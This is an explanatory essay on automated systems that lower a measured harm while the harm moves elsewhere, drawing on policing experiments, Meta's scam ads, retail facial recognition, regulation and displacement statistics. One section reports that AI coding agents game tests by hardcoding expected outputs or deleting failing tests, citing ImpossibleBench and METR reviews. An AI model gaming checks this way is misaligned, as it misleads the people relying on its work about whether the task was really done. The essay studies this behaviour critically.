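A much larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, which used no AI, had a less encouraging result. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city in 2016 to select 1,919 streets with crime problems, each running from one intersection to the next. They randomly chose 756 of these for extra patrols, which raised the time officers spent there from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. They also chose 201 streets for municipal services such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, and 75 streets received both. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol area had about 130 streets, so the other streets each lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

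The researchers had crime records for all 136,984 streets in the city. They looked for displacement by comparing streets within 250 metres of a treated street with streets further away. They also surveyed about 24,000 people. Among those who had been victims of a crime other than homicide, only about 27% said they had reported it. People on streets with extra patrols were no more likely than others to say they would report a crime in future, which suggests that changes in reporting did not distort the results.

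The two programmes together prevented an estimated 101 crimes on the treated streets, but crime on nearby streets rose by an estimated 914. The net increase was 813 crimes, or about 2% of the city's crime.

| | Estimated net change over eight months | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
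| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment does not prove that patrols increased crime, but it is good evidence against a large benefit. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), rules out a fall of more than 2% in total crime. There is also fairly good evidence that property and violent crime responded differently, since a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 7% of the time.

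Blattman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. Someone who wants to steal a phone can look for one a few streets away after seeing a police officer, but someone in a drunken argument may have calmed down by the next day. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. If the explanation is right, it supports the more optimistic reading of the Pittsburgh results, since the software there predicted only violence. But Pittsburgh's count included robbery, which is motivated by money, as theft is.

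The estimated displacement from the extra patrols was tiny on any one street, at about one additional crime for every 60 nearby streets over eight months, but it added up to 872 crimes across the 52,095 streets close to a patrolled one. The patrols directly prevented an estimated 74 crimes, so a much smaller displacement, about one additional crime for every 700 nearby streets, would have cancelled the benefit. Even an experiment of this size cannot detect a change that small.

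Having thousands of streets also helps less than it seems to. Streets in the crowded centre are close to a treated street in almost any random draw, while streets on the outskirts seldom are, so the streets behave statistically more like dozens of clusters. When the researchers ignored this, they estimated large and highly significant displacement, which mostly disappeared once they corrected for it. The result also depends on how they define exposure. When they counted the patrolled streets nearby, instead of only checking whether there was at least one, the estimate for patrols changed sign and became indistinguishable from zero.

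The Bogotá study is therefore weaker evidence of displacement than it appears from its headline numbers. Although the records covered the whole city, the researchers acknowledge that their comparison misses thieves who moved to a distant neighbourhood. A saturation design, which varies the share of treated streets between districts, would capture more of that movement.

### What the reviews find

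Most earlier research supports hot spot policing. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised experiments. Where researchers measured effects on the surrounding area, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to be displaced there. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined results from 16 studies and found a similar tendency, though the average change in nearby areas was not statistically significant.

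Blattman and colleagues think these reviews are too confident. The typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and many checked only the nearest one or two blocks. Yet in one earlier review, eight of 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas were so precise that chance would produce them less than one time in a thousand. The Bogotá study never reached that precision, even with nearly 2,000 streets. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many studies understated their uncertainty, and that the true range includes large effects in both directions.

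This criticism is persuasive about the precision of the evidence for diffusion, but it is not evidence for displacement. It applies less to the finding, supported by most of the tests, that crime falls where police patrol.

*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examines 3,423 police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, and also finds no detectable displacement of violence to nearby areas or later periods. An extra hour of police presence reduced violent crime in a small area by an average of 21% over a six-hour period. Displacement of theft is harder to rule out. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires, police began guarding certain institutions, and car theft fell sharply on the blocks they protected. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) reanalyses data from 876 city blocks and notes that nobody observed where the thieves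 went, so some thefts could have moved to other parts of the city.

### Whether patrols treat a cause

Critics of hot spot policing often object that it addresses a location but not the causes of crime. Criminologists who study opportunity would reply that the location is one of the causes. In their account, as Braga and colleagues describe it, a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and no one to protect that target. An unlit corner beside an abandoned building and a busy road attracts drug dealers, and police can keep arresting them without noticeably reducing the trade, because the corner attracts new ones.

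By that reasoning, a patrol removes one cause while it is there, but it does not repair the street light or settle the feud. In Fortaleza, the researchers found no lasting effect after the police left. This matters less in a temporary hot spot, where keeping two groups apart for a week may be enough to prevent a shooting and the retaliation that would have followed. In a chronic hot spot, the police would have to keep coming back.

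Bogotá's municipal services were meant to change the places themselves. Reported crime fell by 45.6% on the streets that received both services and patrols, according to the journal version's results as summarised in *Micro Places* by CEBCP, an American policing research centre. Only 75 streets received both, and by chance they had started with more crime than the others, so the combination needs another trial before a city relies on it.

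### Crime prediction in 2025 and 2026

The Pittsburgh project ended in December 2019, and the city suspended its crime prediction programme in June 2020 amid concern about racial bias. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from an association of American defence lawyers, says that New Orleans and Oakland banned predictive policing in the following months. Hagerstown had already cancelled its predictive policing software in 2018. A study there found that crimes people reported at a police station had skewed the predictions.

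Police are still pursuing predictive policing. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute in July 2026, describes it as one of the most debated and most misunderstood police strategies. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, November 2026) describes a system that helps police reach emergencies faster and prevent crime. Displacement is a concern only for crime prevention, since an emergency that has already happened cannot move elsewhere.

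Some American agencies now make predictions about people instead of places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police. Officers stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. The number of seizures from these stops would be a poor measure of success for the same reason that Meta's count of removed scam ads is.

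## What the cases share, and whether the deployer specified the wrong goal

In each of the six deployments, a count fell or could easily have fallen, but the causes differ, and so do the people who bear the remaining harm.

| Deployment | What people counted | Why the count fell, as far as is known | Did anyone look for displacement? | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in supermarkets | Logged incidents | Staff turned known offenders away, and others stopped coming | The retailers have published no estimate | Other shops and their staff |
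| Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram | User reports, and ads that turned up in regulators' searches | Meta removed ads, some of them because regulators would find them | Meta did, internally, and found that ads moved abroad | Users in countries without advertiser verification |
| Moderation of posts | Posts removed | Meta began to require more confidence before removing a post | Researchers did, for bans on Reddit | The people whom abusive posts target |
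| Fraud detection at banks | Alerts, and losses to scams | A bank can cut alerts by changing a threshold; a refund rule probably reduced losses | Evaluators did, but could not tell how much the rule had displaced | Victims whose payments the rule excludes |
| Warnings of low blood pressure | Time below 65 mmHg | Clinicians treated patients earlier | Low pressure does not move between patients; trials looked for organ injury instead | Patients who still suffer complications |
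| Crime prediction in Pittsburgh | Serious violence in predicted hot spots | Patrols probably deterred offenders | Researchers did, on adjacent blocks, and found no increase | Possibly people further away |

A deployer usually counts only what its own records cover. A supermarket logs incidents on its own premises, so it doesn't record thefts that move next door, even though nobody is hiding them. Pittsburgh is an exception because the police already had records for the neighbouring blocks.

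The cases also differ in what moves the harm. A thief or a fraudster has to decide to go elsewhere, and some don't. Meta's software sent blocked ads to other countries automatically. In the surgery case no harm moves, but it is unclear whether the measurement matters to the patient.

### The argument for blaming the specification

It is tempting to give all these cases one explanation:

1. The deployer wanted less harm.
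2. It specified a lower count.
3. The system delivered the lower count, but the harm did not fall with it.
4. Therefore, the fault lies in the specification.

Specifying the wrong goal is a real kind of error. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the term "problem formulation" for the step of translating a real-world problem into something a model can predict. A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people might have a model predict how likely an applicant is to miss a payment. That is a slightly different target, since someone can miss one payment and still repay the whole loan. One way to check the chosen target is to see whether it also predicts related outcomes. A shop could do the same with its incident log. If the log tracks theft, the stores with the most entries should also be missing the most stock.

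As a general explanation, though, the argument has trouble with each of its premises.

Deployers don't always want to reduce harm, or at least not for everyone. The management scholar Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) describes a related problem. One of its examples is orphanages, which were supposed to place children in good homes but gave their directors larger budgets and more prestige for keeping more children. Kerr attributed some of these cases to a fascination with objective criteria, which is an honest mistake. But he also listed hypocrisy as a cause, because some of the people setting the rewards were getting the behaviour they wanted, whatever they claimed.

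It is also unclear who specified the lower count. Facial recognition software compares faces and is not designed to reduce the number of logged incidents. Sainsbury's used that number to measure the results when it reported a 46% fall. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports, from six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team, that people always negotiate what problem a project is meant to solve, and seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The same could happen at a supermarket chain. A manager might ask for less theft, an analyst might explain that the company only has an incident log, and a supplier might offer a dashboard that plots it. They could then overlook what happens at the shop next door without anyone having decided to ignore it.

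It is also not always clear that the system caused the lower count. The 46% fall at Sainsbury's has no published comparison with other stores, and investment scam ads in Taiwan fell by 96% after the government introduced several measures at once.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a better specification would have led to less harm. Suppose a town has five shops, each with 100 thefts a month, and one shop installs cameras that move 30 of its thefts to the other four. Theft at that shop falls by 30%, but the town still has 500 thefts a month. Measuring the town's total would reveal that the cameras had failed, but it would reduce theft only if the shop then found something that worked. The specification is to blame only to the extent that it kept the deployer from a better option.

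In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this can happen when workers divide their attention between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are not. Suppose a store manager has ten hours a week for security. Each hour spent turning away known offenders removes four thefts from the store's log, but three of those thefts happen at other shops instead. Each hour spent preparing evidence for prosecutions prevents two thefts in the town, only one of them at the store.

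| How the manager spends the ten hours | Fall in the store's log | Fall in thefts across the town |
|---|---|---|
| Turning away known offenders | 40 | 10 |
| Preparing evidence | 10 | 20 |

A manager who gets a bonus for a shorter log will spend all ten hours at the door, although preparing evidence would prevent twice as many thefts. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to reduce such a bonus or even pay a fixed salary. The employer could also give the two tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. If the cameras took no time or money from prosecutions, rewarding a shorter log would do less damage.

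### Whether the deployer would change the goal

One way to tell a mistaken goal from a deliberate one is to ask whether the deployer would change the goal after learning where the harm had moved.

If a large trial showed that preventing low blood pressure did nothing for patients' kidneys or survival, a hospital would almost certainly reconsider that goal, because doctors would have little reason to keep pursuing it. Foodstuffs North Island probably would not reconsider its goal if it learned that barred offenders were stealing from a competitor instead. It could still say that its own staff were safer, which is the purpose it gives for the system.

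Meta's case comes closest to testing whether the deployer specified the wrong goal. Its staff wrote that blocking ads in some countries moved both the revenue and the harm to other countries. The company still chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Meta's spokesman argued that other tools work better than verification. If Meta's managers believed this, they disagreed with their staff about how to reduce fraud and may have wanted less of it everywhere. But verification would also have been expensive. Meta feared losing up to 4.8% of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion a year at the 2024 level.

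One weakness of the test is that the answer depends on what the change would cost. Most deployers would change their goal if it cost nothing, and few would if it ruined them. A deployer might also change its goal only because the facts had become public. Most deployers have never looked for displacement, so one can only guess what they would do, but their willingness to look is some evidence. Foodstuffs already collects incident figures from more than 300 stores and could compare the stores closest to its cameras with those further away. If a deployer repeatedly declines such an easy check, it is harder to believe that the deployer would act on the result.

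### Mistakes and costs to other people

If the blood pressure warnings turn out not to help, they are the best example of a mistaken proxy. Clinicians, patients and the manufacturer would all have wanted healthier patients but relied on a measurement that did not capture health. Better evidence would correct the mistake, and researchers are already running trials to get it. Counting removed posts was a similar mistake, and Facebook's own head of integrity told people to look at prevalence instead.

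The supermarkets' goal is different. "Fewer assaults and thefts in our stores" accurately describes what the company wants, and another supermarket chain would probably state its goal the same way. But the goal leaves some of the harm to others, which economists call an externality, and stating it more carefully will not remove that harm.

Making the deployer bear some of the cost can help. After the British refund rule made the banks that hold fraudsters' accounts pay half of each refund, those with the worst records cut the rate of scam money they received by more than half. These banks already knew that fraud was bad, but the rule gave them a reason to spend money on preventing it.

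Pittsburgh fits neither description. The measure there was serious violent crime, which is very close to the harm itself, and there is no sign that anyone specified the wrong goal.

### Measures that come from outside the deployer

When Meta cleaned up its Ad Library in Japan, its staff managed the measure for an observer by removing the ads that regulators were likely to find. If the aim was to avoid a verification law, Meta specified its goal well, and calling this a specification failure would understate its responsibility. The regulators made the mistake of relying on a test that the company could prepare for.

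Sometimes an outside body chooses the measure and the deployer complies. The British refund rule covers scam payments between British accounts through two payment systems. A bank that wants to reduce its refund bill will concentrate on those payments, and if fraudsters persuade its customers to send money abroad instead, the bank has still complied. If the rule's scope is wrong, whoever wrote it is mainly responsible, but the bank can see its customers' foreign payments and could protect those customers without waiting for a rule.

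A deployer may also get its measure from the product it buys. The blood pressure monitor comes with an index that predicts readings below 65 mmHg, so a hospital that buys it also gets that threshold, which may be too low for some patients. Liu and colleagues point out that many public bodies have to buy predictive systems because they lack the data and staff to build their own. Vendors usually supply the performance figures, which often come from a different population. Liu and colleagues add that most such systems have benchmarks for predictive accuracy but no mechanism that holds anyone accountable for better outcomes. A hospital that buys the monitor can still count kidney injuries, but it has to decide to do so on its own.

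In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They identify a set of recurring flaws and argue that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids them. In the 2024 journal version, they say these flaws cause the systems "to fail on their own terms". That standard, which judges a system by what its promoters said it would do, is also reasonable for a shop or a bank.

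But their argument covers few of the six deployments. Facial recognition identifies people instead of predicting what they will do, and the Pittsburgh software made predictions about places. It would also be unfair to blame a developer for everything a deployer does with its software. A company that supplies face-matching software, for example, cannot stop a retailer from announcing that logged incidents have halved.

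### Coding agents that pass the tests

Sometimes the system itself finds a shortcut that its deployer did not want. The clearest examples come from coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Programmers often check an agent's work with automated tests, and an agent can make the tests pass without fixing the bug.

Suppose an online shop's software overcharges for delivering heavy parcels, and a test checks that a 3 kg parcel costs £6 to deliver. An agent can correct the formula, or it can add a line that returns £6 whenever the weight is exactly 3 kg. The test passes either way, but with the added line, a customer with a 4 kg parcel still pays too much. An agent that has permission to edit the tests can also delete the one that fails.

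Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by altering tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by disregarding them. Leading models of the time often passed. Those passes are much stronger evidence of shortcuts than an ordinary failure rate, because no honest solution could have passed.

Human reviews show a wider gap between passing tests and doing good work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) that an agent using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of its changes were ready to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review work by more recent agents. The maintainers would have rejected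 about half of the changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Newer benchmarks are meant to close this gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the coding company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would accept an agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders run tests withheld from the agent, then apply maintainers' criteria for whether the change behaves correctly, whether it breaks anything that worked before, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

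FrontierCode measures whether the work is good enough, and shortcuts are only one reason it might not be. A maintainer might also reject an honest attempt because it is clumsy or incomplete, so the model did not necessarily take shortcuts on the other half.

The company using the agent would change the goal as soon as it found the extra line about 3 kg parcels, so it did not get what it wanted. The specification is at fault in the sense that the test did not capture what the company meant. But no finite set of tests could capture that completely, and a human programmer who added the line could not defend it by pointing out that the test had passed, because the programmer would be expected to understand what the test was for. Some of the fault therefore lies with how the developer trained the agent.

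A regulator who searches the Ad Library for words Meta has no reason to expect is using the same method as a programmer who holds back tests. The method is easier to use on software, because a programmer can run the same code against a hundred new tests in an afternoon, while a regulator who repeats a search next month sees different ads from different fraudsters.

### Whether a shop or bank should have to cure the causes

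A shop can reply that none of this is its job, because it can't treat addiction, raise incomes or run the courts, and its customers didn't ask it to. A bank can make a similar argument about criminal gangs overseas.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames a supermarket for failing to end shoplifting. But a deployer with no duty to cure the causes can still have other duties. It should not claim that crime has fallen when its only evidence is its own log. It is also more responsible for harm that it moves itself than for harm that somebody else decides to move. A thief who leaves one shop chooses to steal from another. Meta's software spent a blocked ad's budget in Malaysia without the fraudster having to choose anything, and Meta could have changed the software.

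The limits on what one shop can do are also a reason to judge the results across many shops together. Suppose ten shops have 100 thefts each, and a camera system moves 27 thefts from any shop that installs it to the other nine, three to each. The first shop to install it drops to 73 thefts. If all ten install it, each loses 27 thefts and gains 27 from the others, so they all have 100 again and have all paid for cameras. Every shop made a sensible decision, and none could have avoided the result by writing a better specification. Real systems usually prevent some of the harm outright, so the outcome would seldom be this bad, but only someone with figures from all ten shops, such as the police, an insurer or a trade association, could find out how bad it was.

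### What the Rite Aid order requires

The best-known American legal action over facial recognition in shops concerned mistaken identity. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint alleging that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent people, searched them, ordered them to leave or accused them of shoplifting in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

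Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A court approved the settlement in February 2024, and the FTC issued its order on 5 March. *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. If the company uses another automated biometric security system during the ban, or facial recognition after it, it must assess the risks to consumers beforehand and every year afterwards. It must test how often the system is wrong, record whether each match was accurate, and check whether errors fall more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age. It must stop using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the matches are likely to be accurate.

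These provisions don't require Rite Aid to show that theft fell or to find out whether it moved elsewhere. The detailed requirements are about false matches and how staff respond to them, so a system that never misidentified anyone could satisfy all the accuracy tests even if it pushed every thief into the shop next door. The order also refers broadly to harm to consumers from the "operation" of a system. A lawyer could perhaps argue that this includes a shopper whom a barred offender attacks somewhere else, but a shop that loses goods to a displaced thief is not a consumer.

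Accuracy still matters for measuring displacement. A shared watchlist could help show where a barred person goes next, but according to the complaint, Rite Aid's system sometimes reported the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Anyone who used those alerts to study displacement would have mistaken many sightings of different people for one person moving between stores.

The order binds only Rite Aid, although other retailers can read it as a guide to what the FTC considers unfair. It now has little practical effect on Rite Aid. The Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) reports that the chain had closed its last stores by October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

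### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on deployers. The most relevant ones here cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

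Few of the six deployments match the list, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces. The list includes remote biometric identification, which would probably cover a shop that compares every customer's face with a watchlist. The only advertising it mentions is the targeting of job advertisements, and it does not mention the moderation of posts. It includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The entries on policing cover the risk that a particular person will offend or become a victim, so software that predicts only where crime will happen, as in Pittsburgh, seems to fall outside them. A blood pressure monitor, if the Act treats it as high-risk, would come under the rules for regulated products. The supermarkets, the banks and the Pittsburgh police are outside the EU, so the comparison shows only how the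 Act would treat similar systems within the EU.

For a system that does qualify, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. These duties concern how the system operates, and none expressly requires the deployer to find out whether the harm it wanted to reduce has fallen or moved elsewhere.

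Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a developer may be able to require a check for displacement indirectly, by writing it into those instructions. A shop might then have to compare its incidents with those at nearby branches. Developers have little commercial reason to add such an instruction, since the result could make their product look worse.

Article 27 comes closer to covering displaced harm. It requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it (Future of Life Institute, *Article 27*). They must identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks to them. The wording isn't limited to people the system scans or scores, so if patrols or cameras are likely to push violence into the next district, its residents are arguably among those affected.

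But the duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples, so an ordinary supermarket is probably exempt. A police force that used a high-risk system would have to make the assessment, send the results to the authorities, and update the assessment if it thought the affected groups or the risks had changed. The article does not require the force to count crimes in the next district before or after deploying the system, so it could predict that crime would not move there and never learn that it was wrong.

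## How an evaluation can tell displaced harm from reduced harm

A police force can check whether its system pushes crime into the next district by counting crimes there before and after deployment. Shops, platforms and banks can do something similar. But they have to choose the comparison carefully, because one standard evaluation method can make displaced harm look like an extra reduction.

### The quantity to estimate

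The public has an interest in net harm, the change in harm summed over everyone the system affects, including people who have no connection with the deployer:

net harm = harm to everyone with the system − harm to everyone without it

The net change in harm is the total with the system minus the total there would have been without it, so a negative figure is an improvement. The second total is a counterfactual, so last year's total can't simply be used in its place. Suppose a store has 60 thefts with cameras and would have had 100 without them, while nearby shops have 525 and would have had 500. The net change is 585 − 600 = −15, or 15 fewer thefts.

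The total should also include harm that the system itself causes, such as when a bank blocks an honest payment or a shop ejects the wrong customer. It then combines different kinds of harm. If cameras prevent ten assaults in a store and the same people commit 15 extra thefts elsewhere, there are five more incidents, but most people would call that an improvement. An evaluator can report assaults and thefts separately, or weight each offence, for example by its typical prison sentence. Either is defensible if the evaluator chooses before seeing the results. Otherwise, a deployer could keep trying different weights until the system appeared to succeed.

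### How an ordinary comparison can mislead

Evaluators often use difference-in-differences. They take the change in harm in places that received a system and subtract the change in similar places that did not. The method assumes that the second group shows what would have happened without the system, which is false if harm moves into that group.

In this example, a store has 16 fewer incidents after it installs cameras, but eight of those incidents move to the evaluator's control store.

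| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store with cameras | 100 | 84 | −16 |
| Control store | 100 | 108 | +8 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −24 |
| Both stores together | | | −8 |

The evaluator reports a fall of 24, but the net fall is eight. The evaluator counts the eight displaced incidents as a benefit twice, once when they leave the first store and again when they arrive at the second. As in the earlier example of the 50 shops, the system looks better when more harm moves.

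Adding control stores does not solve the problem. If the eight incidents had spread evenly over eight control stores, each would have had one more, and the estimated fall would have been 17. That is close to the actual fall of 16 at the first store, but still about twice the net fall. A large control group gives a better estimate of the change at the store with cameras, but it does not measure the net change across all the stores.

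Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error and can hide a real reduction, as in the University of Surrey's car parks.

### The weighted displacement quotient

An evaluation can tell displaced harm from reduced harm by separating the places where harm might move from the places that show the general trend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises using at least three areas: one that receives the intervention, one or more to which the problem might move, and a control area that the intervention cannot influence.

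Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, combine the three in a single number, the weighted displacement quotient, which they developed to measure whether burglary schemes in Britain moved crime nearby. A is the number of crimes in the target area, B the number in a surrounding buffer and C the number in the control area, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

weighted displacement quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

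Dividing by C removes the general trend. The denominator then measures how much the target area improved relative to the control area, and the numerator measures how the buffer changed.

Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 100 to 60, crimes in the buffer rise from 200 to 216, and crimes in the control area stay at 1,000. The numerator of the weighted displacement quotient is 0.216 − 0.200, or 0.016, and the denominator is 0.060 − 0.100, or −0.040. The quotient is therefore −0.4, which means the buffer gained 40% as many crimes as the target area lost. If displacement explains the whole increase, it offset 40% of the reduction in the target area. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) explains how to interpret other values.

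| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in the target area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Benefits spread to the buffer, which improved more than the target area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread to the buffer, which improved less than the target area |
| 0 | The buffer followed the general trend |
| Between 0 and −1 | Crime moved to the buffer, but less than the target area lost |
| Below −1 | The buffer's increase outweighed the target area's gain |

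The condition in the heading matters because the quotient can be positive even when crime rises in both areas. If crime rose from 100 to 110 in the target area and from 200 to 210 in the buffer, the quotient would be +1. The quotient is also erratic when crime in the target area hardly changes. If crime there fell from 100 to 98 while crime in the buffer rose from 200 to 204, the quotient would be −2, which looks alarming but reflects only a few crimes.

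Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive and indicates the possible presence of displacement, not its absolute size. For the size, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a companion formula from Bowers and Johnson, the total net effect:

total net effect = (A0 × C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 × C1/C0 − B1)

In the example, this is 40 − 16, or 24 crimes prevented. The control area can change this result completely. In one of the Center's illustrations, crime falls from 200 to 100 in the response area, rises from 100 to 150 in one nearby area and falls from 75 to 50 in another, for a net reduction of 75. But suppose crime in a distant control area fell by 20% over the same period. Without the intervention, the three areas would then have had 160, 80 and 60 crimes. That total of 300 is the same as the total with the intervention, so the net effect would be zero.

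Neither formula shows how much of the result could be chance. If crimes occur independently at a steady rate, the estimate of 24 prevented crimes has a 95% range from about 71 fewer crimes to 23 more, and chance variation in the control area would widen it. With ten times as many crimes in every area, the same calculation would give an estimate of 240 prevented crimes, with a range of about 91 to 389. An evaluator with small counts should not conclude much from the quotient.

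### Where to look

The result also depends on the buffer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends an area that harm has a logical reason to move to, that is about the right size, and that has no other interventions. A buffer that is too large can hide displaced crime, because 16 extra crimes are an 8% increase in an area that had 200 but only a 0.3% increase in one that had 5,000. A buffer that is too small may miss the extra crimes altogether.

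Using several buffers is a sensible precaution. Cahill studied the rebuilding of public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., using two rings around each site, one covering the first 1,000 feet and the other the next 1,000. In Washington, the quotients for different rings and periods consistently indicated that benefits had spread, but in Milwaukee they were mixed, and some indicated displacement. An evaluator who had calculated only one quotient for Milwaukee could have concluded either that benefits had spread or that harm had been displaced.

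The most logical destination for displaced harm is not always the nearest. A street prostitution market, for example, may move to an existing market in another part of town. For a supermarket with cameras, the obvious candidates are competitors within a short drive. For the scam ads that Meta blocked in Taiwan, they are the other countries the same advertisers had selected, however far away. For the British refund rule, they are the payment types it excludes.

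Evaluators mainly check whether harm has moved to another place. The 102 studies in a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers made 572 checks for various kinds of displacement, according to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

| Type of displacement | Share of all checks | Checks that found displacement | Checks that found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 47% | 23% | 37% |
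| Offence | 24% | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 9% | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 5% | 36% | 16% |

Overall, displacement and diffusion were about equally common, at 26% and 27% of checks. Evaluators usually looked for displacement between places, but they found it more often in the few checks they made between times or targets. This does not prove that displacement between times or targets is more common, because there were only 31 checks for movement in time, and evaluators may have made them where they already suspected it. Still, an evaluation that finds no displacement to neighbouring streets may have missed displacement to other times or targets.

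The control area, by contrast, should be too far away for displaced harm to reach. A supermarket in another region is unlikely to receive a shoplifter who leaves an Auckland store, but theft there may follow a different trend. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using synthetic control, which combines several distant places into a weighted average whose trend matched the target area's before the system arrived. The match does not guarantee that the two would have kept following the same trend without the system, but it is better than relying on one distant store.

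### Varying the share of places that get the system

An experiment can measure spillover directly if it varies how many people or places in each area receive the intervention. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, which tested whether educated young people in France who received job-search help took jobs that others would have got.

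The researchers randomised in two stages. First, they randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each market would get the offer. Unassisted people in markets where nobody received help show what happens without the programme. Comparing them with unassisted people in markets where many others received help shows how the programme affects bystanders.

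The offer of help significantly raised an unemployed person's chance of being in stable work eight months later. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible workers who were not in the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. A conventional trial would have detected the initial gains but missed the effect on other workers. Crepon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

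A supermarket chain could use the same design. In this hypothetical version, every town has ten shops, and each shop would have 100 thefts a month without cameras. A camera reduces thefts at its shop by 20 a month. Twelve of those thefts move to other shops in town, and the other eight do not happen.

| Share of shops with cameras | Thefts per shop with cameras | Thefts per shop without | Average per shop |
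|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 80 | 112 | 96 |
| All | 92 | | 92 |

An evaluator who compared shops only within the half-covered towns would report 32 fewer thefts per camera. But the shops without cameras in those towns have 12 more thefts than shops in towns with no cameras, which shows that the cameras displaced some thefts. Comparing the towns' averages gives the correct net effect, since covering every shop reduces thefts by eight per shop.

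The design still assumes that harm stays within its area. If the 12 displaced thefts went to the next town, the evaluator would miss them, and if that town were also in the experiment, they would bias the results. Larger areas reduce this problem, but there are fewer of them to randomise, and the precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of areas. Foodstuffs North Island, with 24 camera stores scattered over many towns, could not have run such an experiment on its own. A city with thousands of streets, such as Bogotá, could come closer.

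### When users move between websites

Evaluators of online restrictions can often name a website's nearest substitutes, even though a website has no surrounding area to check for displaced harm. American age-verification laws are a good test. Since 2023, about half the states have required sites with a substantial share of pornography to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, began checking ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws, so people could switch to it. They could also use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else.

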